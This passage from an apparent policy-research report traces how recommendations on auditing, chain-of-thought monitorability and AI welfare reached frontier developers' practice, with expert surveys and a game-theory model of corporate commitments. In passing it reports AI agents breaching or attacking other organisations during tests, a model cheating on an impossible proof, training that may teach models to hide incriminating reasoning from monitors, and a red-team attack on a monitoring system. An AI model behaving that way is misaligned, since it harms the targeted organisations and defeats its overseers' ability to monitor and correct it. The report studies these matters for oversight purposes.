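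Other state measures deal with auditing more directly. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed having state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. The two California proposals complement each other. If a certificate helps a company in court, the company has a reason to look for a lenient certifier, so the state needs a way to discipline certifiers. To address the same problem, Brundage and colleagues proposed an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

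Federal law could override such state rules. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. He found the leaked draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would displace so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

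### Reports or incidents

METR published its first review at Anthropic in the October before the January report, so the report can't have started that work. Three METR employees were among the report's authors, so it probably drew on their experience there. METR had also told readers about Anthropic's redactions in its early reviews, before the Forum made openness about them a condition. In this case, practice seems to have influenced the written standards at least as much as the reverse.

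The Hugging Face attack doesn't explain Anthropic's earlier steps either. METR had reviewed three of the company's risk reports before July, and McCandlish gives the expected acceleration of AI research as the reason for the later study. The summer's incidents may still have influenced Amodei's pledge. In some of them, Anthropic's own models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

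The attack probably mattered much more for OpenAI. It led the company to open internal records to METR and Redwood, and put it under public pressure to do more, though the immediate trigger for Altman's promise was a competitor's promise the same day. Without the attack, OpenAI might well have continued with pre-release tests and occasional outside projects.

The evaluators had more influence over the terms. After a break-in, a company could have hired a security consultancy and kept the results private. Anthropic instead gave up its veto and let METR dispute redactions in public, in large part because people had spent a year working out what an evaluator needs. Apollo negotiated its agreement with OpenAI, and the result likewise resembles Apollo's own proposal.

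Any effect of the 2020 report is the hardest to find. OpenAI, where ten of the report's authors worked, signed its first agreements for embedded assessments more than six years later. By then, its agents had attacked another company and a competitor had already promised such assessments.

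## Comparing cases: what was adopted and by what route

Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms in 2020, including third-party auditing. The whole list is a fairer test of their report's influence than auditing alone, because they wrote it before anyone could know which mechanisms would be adopted.

### The ten mechanisms of 2020

The table shows the furthest stage reached by late 2026 by any leading developer, or by a government or chipmaker where the work was mainly theirs. The stages describe the practice each recommendation was meant to promote, because some recommendations were only to form a task force or run a pilot. Brundage and colleagues foresaw most of the drawbacks.

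| Mechanism | Furthest stage by late 2026 | Main cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Practised at Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff time and exposure of trade secrets |
| Red-teaming | Practised, with some outside verification | Scarce experts, and sharing methods with rivals |
| Bias and safety bounties | Practised for safety, much less for bias | Rewards, and reports of flaws that may have no fix |
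| Incident sharing | Practised, but irregularly | Bad publicity for whichever company shares |
| Audit trails | Promised at Anthropic | Extra engineering, and records that outsiders could use against the company |
| Interpretability research | Practised | Researchers' time |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Practised on small models | Weaker models and more computing |
| Secure hardware | On sale, but use in frontier training is unclear | Slower computing |
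| Detailed accounting of computing power | Stalled in public | Clues to strategy for rivals |
| Computing power for academics | Governments have started | Very little |

Of the proposals, auditing and red-teaming have advanced the most. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic went well beyond the research task force that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The exercise in which METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring system served only one company, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted red-teamers from different companies to form a professional community, partly so that smaller developers could afford good testing. They warned that shared methods might leave every company with the same blind spots.

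In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered outsiders up to $25,000 for a reliable way around their models' safeguards on weapons. The best-known bias bounty is still a contest Twitter held in 2021. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge can quickly see whether a model has given forbidden instructions, whereas people disagree about what counts as bias.

Companies now disclose some embarrassing incidents, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it reported breaking one of its own training rules. But they largely choose when to publish and what to include. Brundage and colleagues had proposed that a neutral organisation collect the details in confidence and publish them without naming the company, so that the most open company wouldn't end up with the worst reputation.

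Audit trails are records of how people built and ran a system. The 2020 recommendation was that standards bodies decide what safety-critical systems must record and publish those standards free of charge. Anthropic's 2026 safety plan includes logging all critical development work, but a company that designs its own log can leave out whatever it prefers not to keep.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is now used in safety testing. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, describes one example. When the model attempted an impossible proof, researchers tracked internal signals they associate with desperation and found that such signals came before some of its cheating.

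Privacy techniques reduce a model's performance much more. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, a method that adds statistical noise so that nobody can extract an individual's data. Google reported that the model performed about as well as unprotected models had roughly five years earlier. Few companies competing to have the best model would accept that loss of performance.

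In one test that Brundage and colleagues cited, training a small image-recognition model on secure hardware, inside a protected part of a processor, took about 5% longer and lowered the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, has this kind of protection built in. Chipmakers can charge for such features, so they have a reason to develop them regardless of what a policy report recommends.

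In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives academic researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies. Brundage and colleagues wanted such support so that people with no financial interest could check companies' technical claims. Developers lose little from this support, though it makes outsiders better able to disprove their claims.

The clearest failure is the recommendation on accounting for computing power. Brundage and colleagues asked for only one detailed estimate, from one project, and explicitly didn't propose making such reports compulsory. OpenAI left the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 out of its March 2023 technical report on the model. METR's staff have since seen data on computing power at Anthropic, but in confidence. The 2020 report suggests why companies might resist publishing. An auditor who knew a company's total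 capacity could notice that its declared projects didn't account for all of it, and ask what the rest was for.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI systems built on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, must write out long reasoning as text. It said a monitor can therefore read some of this reasoning and catch plans to misbehave, unless training or a new design makes the text unreadable or misleading. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Others were at the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. All 41 signed as individuals.

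In the paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and take the results into account when training and releasing models. They accepted that a developer might reasonably let a model's reasoning become a little less readable if the model behaved much better as a result.

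All three companies have since done some of this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets. Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had both signed the 2025 paper, helped write *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). It uses a language model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the text includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Anthropic has discussed problems with readability in the system cards for its most powerful models.

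Publication is still incomplete. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what the three companies had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 against five indicators:

1. Qualified outsiders have access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design.
2. A person can read the reasoning.
3. The reasoning reflects what the model actually computed.
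4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

No company reported all five indicators, but each appeared in at least one company's disclosures. Most of the results came from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

Practice departed from policy most clearly in training. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading the reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake using a new automated system. It found no clear loss of readability but could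 not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic also trained against the reasoning of Opus 4, released in May 2025, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid such training.

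That history is modest evidence that the 2025 paper, or the discussion around it, influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's priorities were unclear before the paper came out in July, and the company later reported the exposures as errors. The evidence on OpenAI points against such influence, because the company attributes its policy to its own experiments, and Korbak and colleagues were already citing OpenAI research on the problem. The paper may have done more to spread OpenAI's idea to other developers than to change OpenAI's own approach.

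The third recommendation is the hardest to assess. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged, in a system card quoted by Davies and Bearman, that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI may have weighed the loss and decided that other safeguards were enough, which the recommendation allows, or it may have decided on commercial grounds and reported the loss afterwards. The disclosure drew public criticism but didn't prevent the release.

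Readable reasoning helps only if someone monitors it. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

### Taking AI welfare seriously

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or have goals and plans of a kind that give them interests of their own. In one illustration, it gave a 90% chance that the ability to feel is enough for moral significance, a 50% chance that certain computations are enough for feeling, and a 50% chance that AI systems will soon perform them. If the three are independent, the chance that some AI systems will soon matter morally in this way is 22.5%. Much more sceptical figures still gave about 2%, which the paper considered too high to ignore.

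"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. It deliberately leaves out expensive measures such as a commitment to halt development. Its most specific request is that each leading company immediately appoint an AI welfare officer with access to information and a formal role in major decisions.

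Kyle Fish, one of the paper's ten authors, worked on it at Eleos AI, a group that researches AI welfare, and joined Anthropic shortly before publication. Anthropic announced a model welfare programme in April 2025.

Anthropic has followed the first recommendation. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which guides the model's training, treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. This also fits the advice of Long and colleagues that models should express degrees of confidence to users instead of flatly denying that they could be conscious.

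Anthropic has also acted on the second recommendation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview included a welfare assessment with findings from Eleos, in line with Long and colleagues' request that companies seek outside input. However, Eleos is hardly independent, because a former Eleos colleague works on the programme it examined.

Anthropic has only partly followed the third recommendation. In August 2025 it gave some models the ability to end abusive conversations, and that November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Long and colleagues had hoped for more permanent arrangements, drawing on citizens' assemblies and the ethics committees that oversee research on people and animals. Fish's job may also differ from the one they described, because a researcher can study welfare without any formal say in a release.

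The report does not deserve all the credit for this. Anthropic had funded the initial research, and Sam Bowman, one of its safety leads, had argued in a personal capacity before publication that the company should lay the groundwork for welfare commitments. The report probably gave people at Anthropic who already cared about the subject a more respectable case and a list of first steps.

### Routes into company policy

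These cases and the histories of safety frameworks and embedded evaluators suggest seven routes by which a recommendation can reach company policy. Several can operate at once.

The shortest route is through co-authors who make decisions inside the company. A research leader helps to write the report, assigns staff to the problem and approves the publication of their work. Jakub Pachocki and Bowen Baker of OpenAI signed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, and both were among the authors when the company released its tests. Yet Pachocki was also OpenAI's chief scientist when it released Astra. A co-author may have the authority to fund research but lack the authority or the desire to hold back a product.

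Staff who change employers carry ideas with them. An institute researcher develops a proposal, is hired by a company to work on the subject, and turns the proposal into tests and procedures there. Fish's move to Anthropic is the clearest example. People also move from companies to institutes. Elizabeth Barnes signed the 2020 report while at OpenAI and the 2025 paper while at METR. This route lasts only as long as the person keeps the job. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked outside the companies when they signed the 2025 paper. All three later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026.

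A ready-made draft from an institute can save a company weeks of work. The institute writes specific wording, a developer that needs a policy copies it, and other developers copy the first one. The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" spread this way from ARC Evals to Anthropic and Magic. Davies and Bearman's indicators have been less successful so far. An earlier version of their paper circulated in July 2026, and by mid-October no company was reporting the full set. Three months is a short time, but technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because companies had already managed each item separately.

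Employees can also force their company to change by learning what it is doing, comparing that with a principle or outside standard, and organising. Managers may give way because skilled staff are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, although it removed that pledge in 2025. Pressure from a few specialists can fail. OpenAI released Astra despite the warnings that Korbak says he gave about monitoring.

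At government summits, officials negotiate a text that company leaders can all sign and set a date by which each company must deliver something. The deadline set at the Seoul summit led several companies to publish safety frameworks, but other signatories missed it by many months. Missing a deadline can embarrass a company, but that puts little pressure on companies that don't care about their standing with the host governments.

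After an incident, managers need to show quickly that they are acting, and they tend to choose a remedy that already exists. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to internal records after the attack on Hugging Face. But a minor incident may lead only to a small repair. Anthropic noticed the minor exposure of Opus 4.6's reasoning but missed the larger error in the same model, and that error later affected Mythos Preview. Redwood argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its development process.

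Law is the slowest of the seven routes and the only one that ends in an enforceable duty. Companies try a practice, experts recommend a version of it to lawmakers, the legislature writes it into a statute, and a regulator can then punish companies that don't comply. California's SB 53 followed this path for safety frameworks. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in 2023, but California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the European Union's AI Act do not require a developer to obtain a licence before it releases a model.

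### Whether companies adopt only what is cheap or already planned

A sceptic could say that companies adopt advice only when it costs them little or when they had already planned to follow it. The claim about cost is better tested with independent estimates, such as those Brundage and colleagues made for the 2020 mechanisms and Long and colleagues made for AI welfare, because it becomes circular if "low cost" just means whatever companies accepted.

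The welfare report fits the claim almost perfectly. It described its recommendations as low-cost, and the company that acted on them had paid for some of the research. OpenAI's work on readable reasoning also fits, since the company already had its own research on the subject. So does interpretability research, which suits the interests of the scientists companies want to hire and may help the companies build better models.

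But some advice was not adopted even though it required little money or staff time. A single estimate of the computing power used in one project would have cost a large company almost nothing. Redwood's admittedly speculative estimate is that a few hours of work would have revealed Anthropic's training error in the earlier models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check against it. Redwood's explanation is that readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, which did not rely on it much in its safety case.

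Companies have also accepted some advice that required sacrifices. Anthropic, for example, gave up its veto over METR's findings. It may have planned to admit evaluators anyway, but it's harder to believe that it had always planned to let them dispute its redactions in public.

Financial cost therefore seems to be the wrong way to predict which recommendations developers will adopt. Developers have been more willing to show sensitive information to a few people under a confidentiality agreement than to publish it, which would explain why auditing advanced while public accounting of computing power did not. They have been even less willing to accept rules that could force them to delay a product. They sometimes delay products after an incident, but Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause, and Long and colleagues did not ask for such a pledge. This pattern fits the cases better than the sceptic's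 claim does, but it is drawn from those same few cases and needs testing on others.

The cases also count against the more generous explanation that developers mainly lacked concrete ideas. When the 2020 report came out, Haydn Belfield, one of its main authors, said in CSER's announcement that almost all AI developers wanted to act responsibly and that it had been "unclear what they can concretely do". If that had been the main obstacle, the easy measures should have spread soon after publication. Some mechanisms needed years of technical work, but reporting the computing power used for a single model required little more than a decision to do it.

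The "already planned" half of the claim is harder to test. For AI welfare, the funding, Bowman's statement and Fish's hiring all came before publication, which makes prior intention very likely, but few other cases have dates this useful for testing the claim.

### The reports nobody studies

A serious weakness of case histories is that people write them about reports that seem to have worked. Suppose institutes publish 200 recommendations, and companies do 20 of those things for their own reasons. A historian looking for successes could ignore the other 180 and write 20 plausible accounts of influence, each with a report followed by a change of policy, even though no report had any effect.

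The list of ten mechanisms partly avoids this problem because it includes recommendations that were not adopted. But the 2020 report is itself famous, and its authors later took prominent jobs at AI companies and the organisations that audit them. An equally sensible report by less well-connected people might have had no effect. Broad wording also makes a report look more influential than it is, since almost any later work on interpretability can count as adoption of a recommendation to support interpretability.

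A better study would start with every joint report published in a given year, successful or not. Researchers would list the recommendations, and graders who didn't know the source of each one would rate its adoption. They would then do the same for recommendations that institutes made without company co-authors, and for safety measures that no report had proposed. If companies adopted the last group just as often, the reports probably made little difference.

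Even that study would miss some influence, because it would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. For example, a manager might abandon a risky plan after reading a report, or a company might reject a proposal in 2020 and remember it during an emergency six years later.

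## Surveys and interviews: what experts and insiders say

Company documents rarely reveal what the people behind them believe, so researchers have asked those people directly. In a 2023 survey, company staff and outside experts agreed almost unanimously on much of what developers should do. In 2024 interviews, policy experts described how companies influence the officials, academics and journalists who might hold them to those practices.

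### The 2023 survey

In spring 2023, seven GovAI researchers set out to learn which safety practices already had broad support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), they sent 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do to 92 experts at developers, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 replied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and by "labs" the researchers meant companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. They chose experts by their publications, jobs and availability, and admitted that they had probably favoured people they knew.

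Respondents scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all 50 statements was 1.39, and all but one had majority support. Seven practices had the support of 98% of respondents: testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release, third-party audits, outside red-teaming, restricting how people can use powerful models, monitoring that use, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

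In this survey, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) supported third-party audits. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed them, a narrow majority of the 92 people invited would still have been in favor. The main reason to doubt the result is therefore the researchers' choice of whom to invite.

The least popular practices were notifying other developers before a release (0.4), not releasing models far more capable than any existing one (0.6), and letting rivals' researchers examine a model before release (0.7). Even these had more supporters than opponents. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' general wording had raised agreement. For example, a "third-party audit" could mean a week with a finished model or months inside the company, and the statements didn't specify when developers should start.

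Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Those at companies were the most supportive overall, but not on every practice.

| Average score | Developers | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other developers' researchers examine models before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
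| Notify a government before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people a model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Company respondents were also less keen than the others on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). Developers later acted in a similar way, letting selected outsiders look at their models while resisting rules that could delay a product. But none of the differences on single practices was statistically significant, and with groups this small the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

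The difference in overall averages was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Schuett and colleagues ran the test on individual ratings rather than on people, and one person could supply up to 50 ratings. Someone who habitually ticks "strongly agree" therefore counts many times, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. The researchers also based some statements on practices that developers already followed or had announced, so company respondents were partly rating their own employers' plans.

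### Which practices became routine

The leading developers now normally use four of the seven most popular practices: capability tests, risk assessments before release, red-teaming and restrictions on use. Safety frameworks commonly include capability tests, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Third-party audits have spread more slowly, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluators work on terms the companies set. Monitoring is also incomplete, since OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

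Outsiders can hardly check whether companies review their research for harms before publishing it. They also know little about how companies test their models. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, suggests that companies often update their internal tests using customer logs and red-teaming results but rarely document this publicly.

Practices from ordinary corporate risk management had less support in 2023. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework a zero for a management-level risk committee because the document didn't mention one, though OpenAI might still have such a committee.

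The experts' ranking poorly predicted what would matter most by 2026. Treating a company's internal use of a model as carefully as a public release came 45th of the 50 practices. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. The list did not include tracking how far models can automate AI research, a main concern of the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, although a respondent suggested adding it.

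### Later surveys

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help, 70% to 86% said the same of risk assessments before release, and 62% to 87% said so of third-party audits.

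Only 7.9% of these experts, about six people, came from industry, so audits and risk assessments remain popular even when hardly any company staff take part. But Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. An expert could think such an audit would work but expect little from one a company arranges for itself.

A much larger study covered risks instead of company practices. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as regulators, most responsible for dealing with the risks. They also rated competition between developers and dangerous AI capabilities as equally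 severe risks, at 3.49 out of 5. If they are right, a company may sincerely support a safety practice but abandon it because a rival won't follow.

### How interviewees describe industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews about regulatory capture in US AI policy, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which mattered most.

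| Channel | Interviews naming it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials in meetings and at dinners and other events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research through money, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
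| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

*Agenda-setting* can be as simple as telling officials that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. It can also involve safety policies. A think-tank executive thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. California passed a law requiring safety frameworks the following year, which fits that view well.

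One interviewee said that university researchers who depend on a company's computers can end up doing research that is useful to the company instead of more exploratory work. Such *academic capture* doesn't require anyone to falsify a result. An example of *information management* is OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

Most of the interviewees feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, and two of those three doubted that it was happening. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that large developers support licences to burden smaller rivals, though companies' aims may have changed as the industry has grown.

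Most interviewees also did not think US policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would have found it hard to agree on which policies meet that test. A law modelled on company frameworks, for example, could be capture or a sensible use of what companies had learned.

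The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changes a law. The list may also have prompted people to mention channels they would not have thought of on their own.

A later study reached a similar result from different evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles published around major AI events for 27 established patterns of influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They found 249 instances, and influence on public debate and expert knowledge was among the most common kinds. That overlaps with what the interviewees called agenda-setting. Most private meetings don't appear in news articles, so the study probably understates ordinary lobbying.

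### Access and authority

Outside researchers can lose access to a model if they fall out with its developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, says that people who probe a model may also face legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators may soften their findings if they become close to the developer's staff. Neither paper measures how often evaluators give in to these pressures.

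*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff who work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. It found that this work had become more professional and routine, but that many staff still lacked training and got uneven support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which may have helped them understand the work but also means their employer has an interest in how the findings look.

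The review covers industry generally, so it doesn't show how much power safety staff have at frontier developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every frontier developer publicly state who can stop a training run or a release, not just who can recommend stopping it. Its example is a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown without having to persuade anyone. At OpenAI, the internal safety group can only make recommendations. A safety researcher there could strongly agree with all 50 practices in the 2023 survey without having the authority to carry out any of them.

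### Consensus or a shared circle

The agreement between company and academic experts could be a real consensus, in which people with different employers and interests looked at the same dangers and reached the same conclusions. But it could also come from a small circle of people who share friends, funders and former workplaces. In that case, the 51 answers contain much less independent judgement than they seem to.

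The names of the respondents support the second explanation. Of the 33 who let Schuett and colleagues publish their names, 12 worked at frontier developers, 11 of them at Google DeepMind. Two worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and one at GovAI, which ran the survey. At least seven of the 33 signed *Frontier AI Regulation* two months later, as did two of the survey's authors. Toby Shevlane, who led the May 2023 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, was also a respondent, and the respondents gave such tests one of the highest scores.

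Uuk's survey leaves out most of the company staff but still has ties to the same circle of people. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI co-wrote both this survey and the 2023 one, from which it took some of its measures. Even Wei's study of capture has links to the circle. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and RAND's Jason Matheny had answered the 2023 survey. The study's acknowledgements thank Uuk and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey.

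*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists who already hold convenient views and don't interfere with their work. The scientists stay honest, but the funding helps them publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent. If something similar happens in AI policy, experts with shared ties could all answer a survey sincerely, and the survey would still give a biased picture of what independent experts think.

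A better sample could help to separate the two explanations. Researchers would define who counts as an expert, list everyone who qualifies, and draw names at random, so that their own acquaintances had no advantage. They would include people with relevant knowledge but few ties to AI companies, such as safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power, whom Schuett and colleagues suggested for future surveys. Another reason to survey people outside the field, according to Casper and colleagues, is that AI researchers tend to be wealthier than most people and to benefit from new technology.

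Each respondent would also report past employers, grants and shareholdings. If support for audits were just as high among people with no ties to developers or their usual funders, belonging to the same circle would be a poor explanation for that support. If support fell steadily as ties weakened, the circle would explain much of it. The survey would have to be larger than any of the 2023 comparisons, with about 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 98% to 85%.

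### Why support is weak evidence of conduct

Even a survey with a perfect sample would measure only opinions. Respondents in 2023 took a median of 11 minutes to judge up to 50 practices, and agreeing had no consequences for them. It would be more revealing to ask whether a company should complete a third-party audit even if this delayed its model by three months while a rival released one. Company staff might answer differently from everyone else, or disagree among themselves.

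Some invited experts discussed this gap soon after, at a workshop during the survey period. Participants listed reasons why companies might not adopt good practices. A company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did too. Cooperation between developers could break competition law, and risks that a company identified and disclosed could become evidence against it in court.

Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive when they lobby in private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports strong expert agreement on research priorities, but it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

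Researchers have mostly studied company practice by asking people about it. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Schuett and colleagues promised anonymity in their 2023 survey, so nobody can compare what the 25 company respondents endorsed with what their teams went on to do.

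## Theory: when a self-commitment holds

An expert gives up nothing by endorsing a safety practice in a survey, but a company that has promised to follow it has to decide what to do once keeping the promise becomes expensive. This section uses a small model to show what that decision depends on and where a joint report could affect it.

### One company and one promise

Take Northgate, the invented developer that promised an evaluator twenty working days with every new model. Suppose it could gain *g* by breaking the promise, for example by launching before a rival. Outsiders would find out with probability *p*, and Northgate would then lose *L* as customers left, staff resigned and officials stopped trusting it. If it cares only about these amounts, it keeps the promise only when

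*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 20, *p* must be at least 0.5. Northgate would gain 10 by cheating, so it keeps its word when the chance of discovery is 60% and the expected loss is 12, but cheats when the chance is 40% and the expected loss is 8.

Secrecy lowers *p*. If the evaluator's contract forbids it from disclosing how many days it had, *p* might fall to 0.2 and the expected loss to 4.

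A larger prize raises *g*. If the early launch is worth 30, Northgate breaks its promise even when discovery is certain, because it loses only 20. Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument about states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise would reassure US adversaries only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise such a government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break the promise. A company that expects its next model to be worth far more than its reputation is in a similar position, except that courts can punish a company more easily than a superpower.

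A legal penalty raises *L*. A fine of 30 on top of the lost reputation brings *L* to 50, and a 20% chance of discovery is then enough. But the fine has to be large compared with *g*. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is less than a day's revenue for any developer subject to the law's main duties. The fine alone would not deter such a company from launching a few days early, though an investigation might also raise *p* by making documents public.

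The gain from cheating also changes over time. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Every week of delay shortens that period, so *g* is probably highest just before a launch, when developers must keep most of their testing promises. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency.

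The model leaves out conscience. If breaking their word would bother Northgate's managers as much as a loss of 6, even if no one found out, *p* needs to be only 0.2. Conscience may matter a good deal at companies whose founders and staff took up the work because they worried about AI.

It also leaves out the possibility of rewriting the promise. Suppose Northgate expects to lose 12 if it secretly breaks the promise, but only 4, through bad publicity, if it announces a weaker policy. It would then amend the policy, save the 10 and come out 6 ahead. A self-commitment therefore holds only if the company would lose at least *g* by breaking it and at least *g* by withdrawing it. Anthropic openly withdrew a promise in its February 2026 revision, and no amount of auditing would have prevented that.

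### Adding a rival

Northgate has a competitor, Calder. Each company can either hold back, finishing its safety tests before release, or race. The first number in each cell is Northgate's payoff and the second is Calder's.

| | Calder holds back | Calder races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northgate holds back** | 30, 30 | 5, 40 |
| **Northgate races** | 40, 5 | 15, 15 |

Both companies prefer both holding back to both racing. But Northgate gains 10 by racing whatever Calder does, since it gets 40 instead of 30 if Calder holds back and 15 instead of 5 if Calder races. The same is true for Calder, so without promises both race and get 15 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

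Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a general version of this table. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They assumed that each company weighs its payoffs by how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate, and they derived five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that the rival will cooperate
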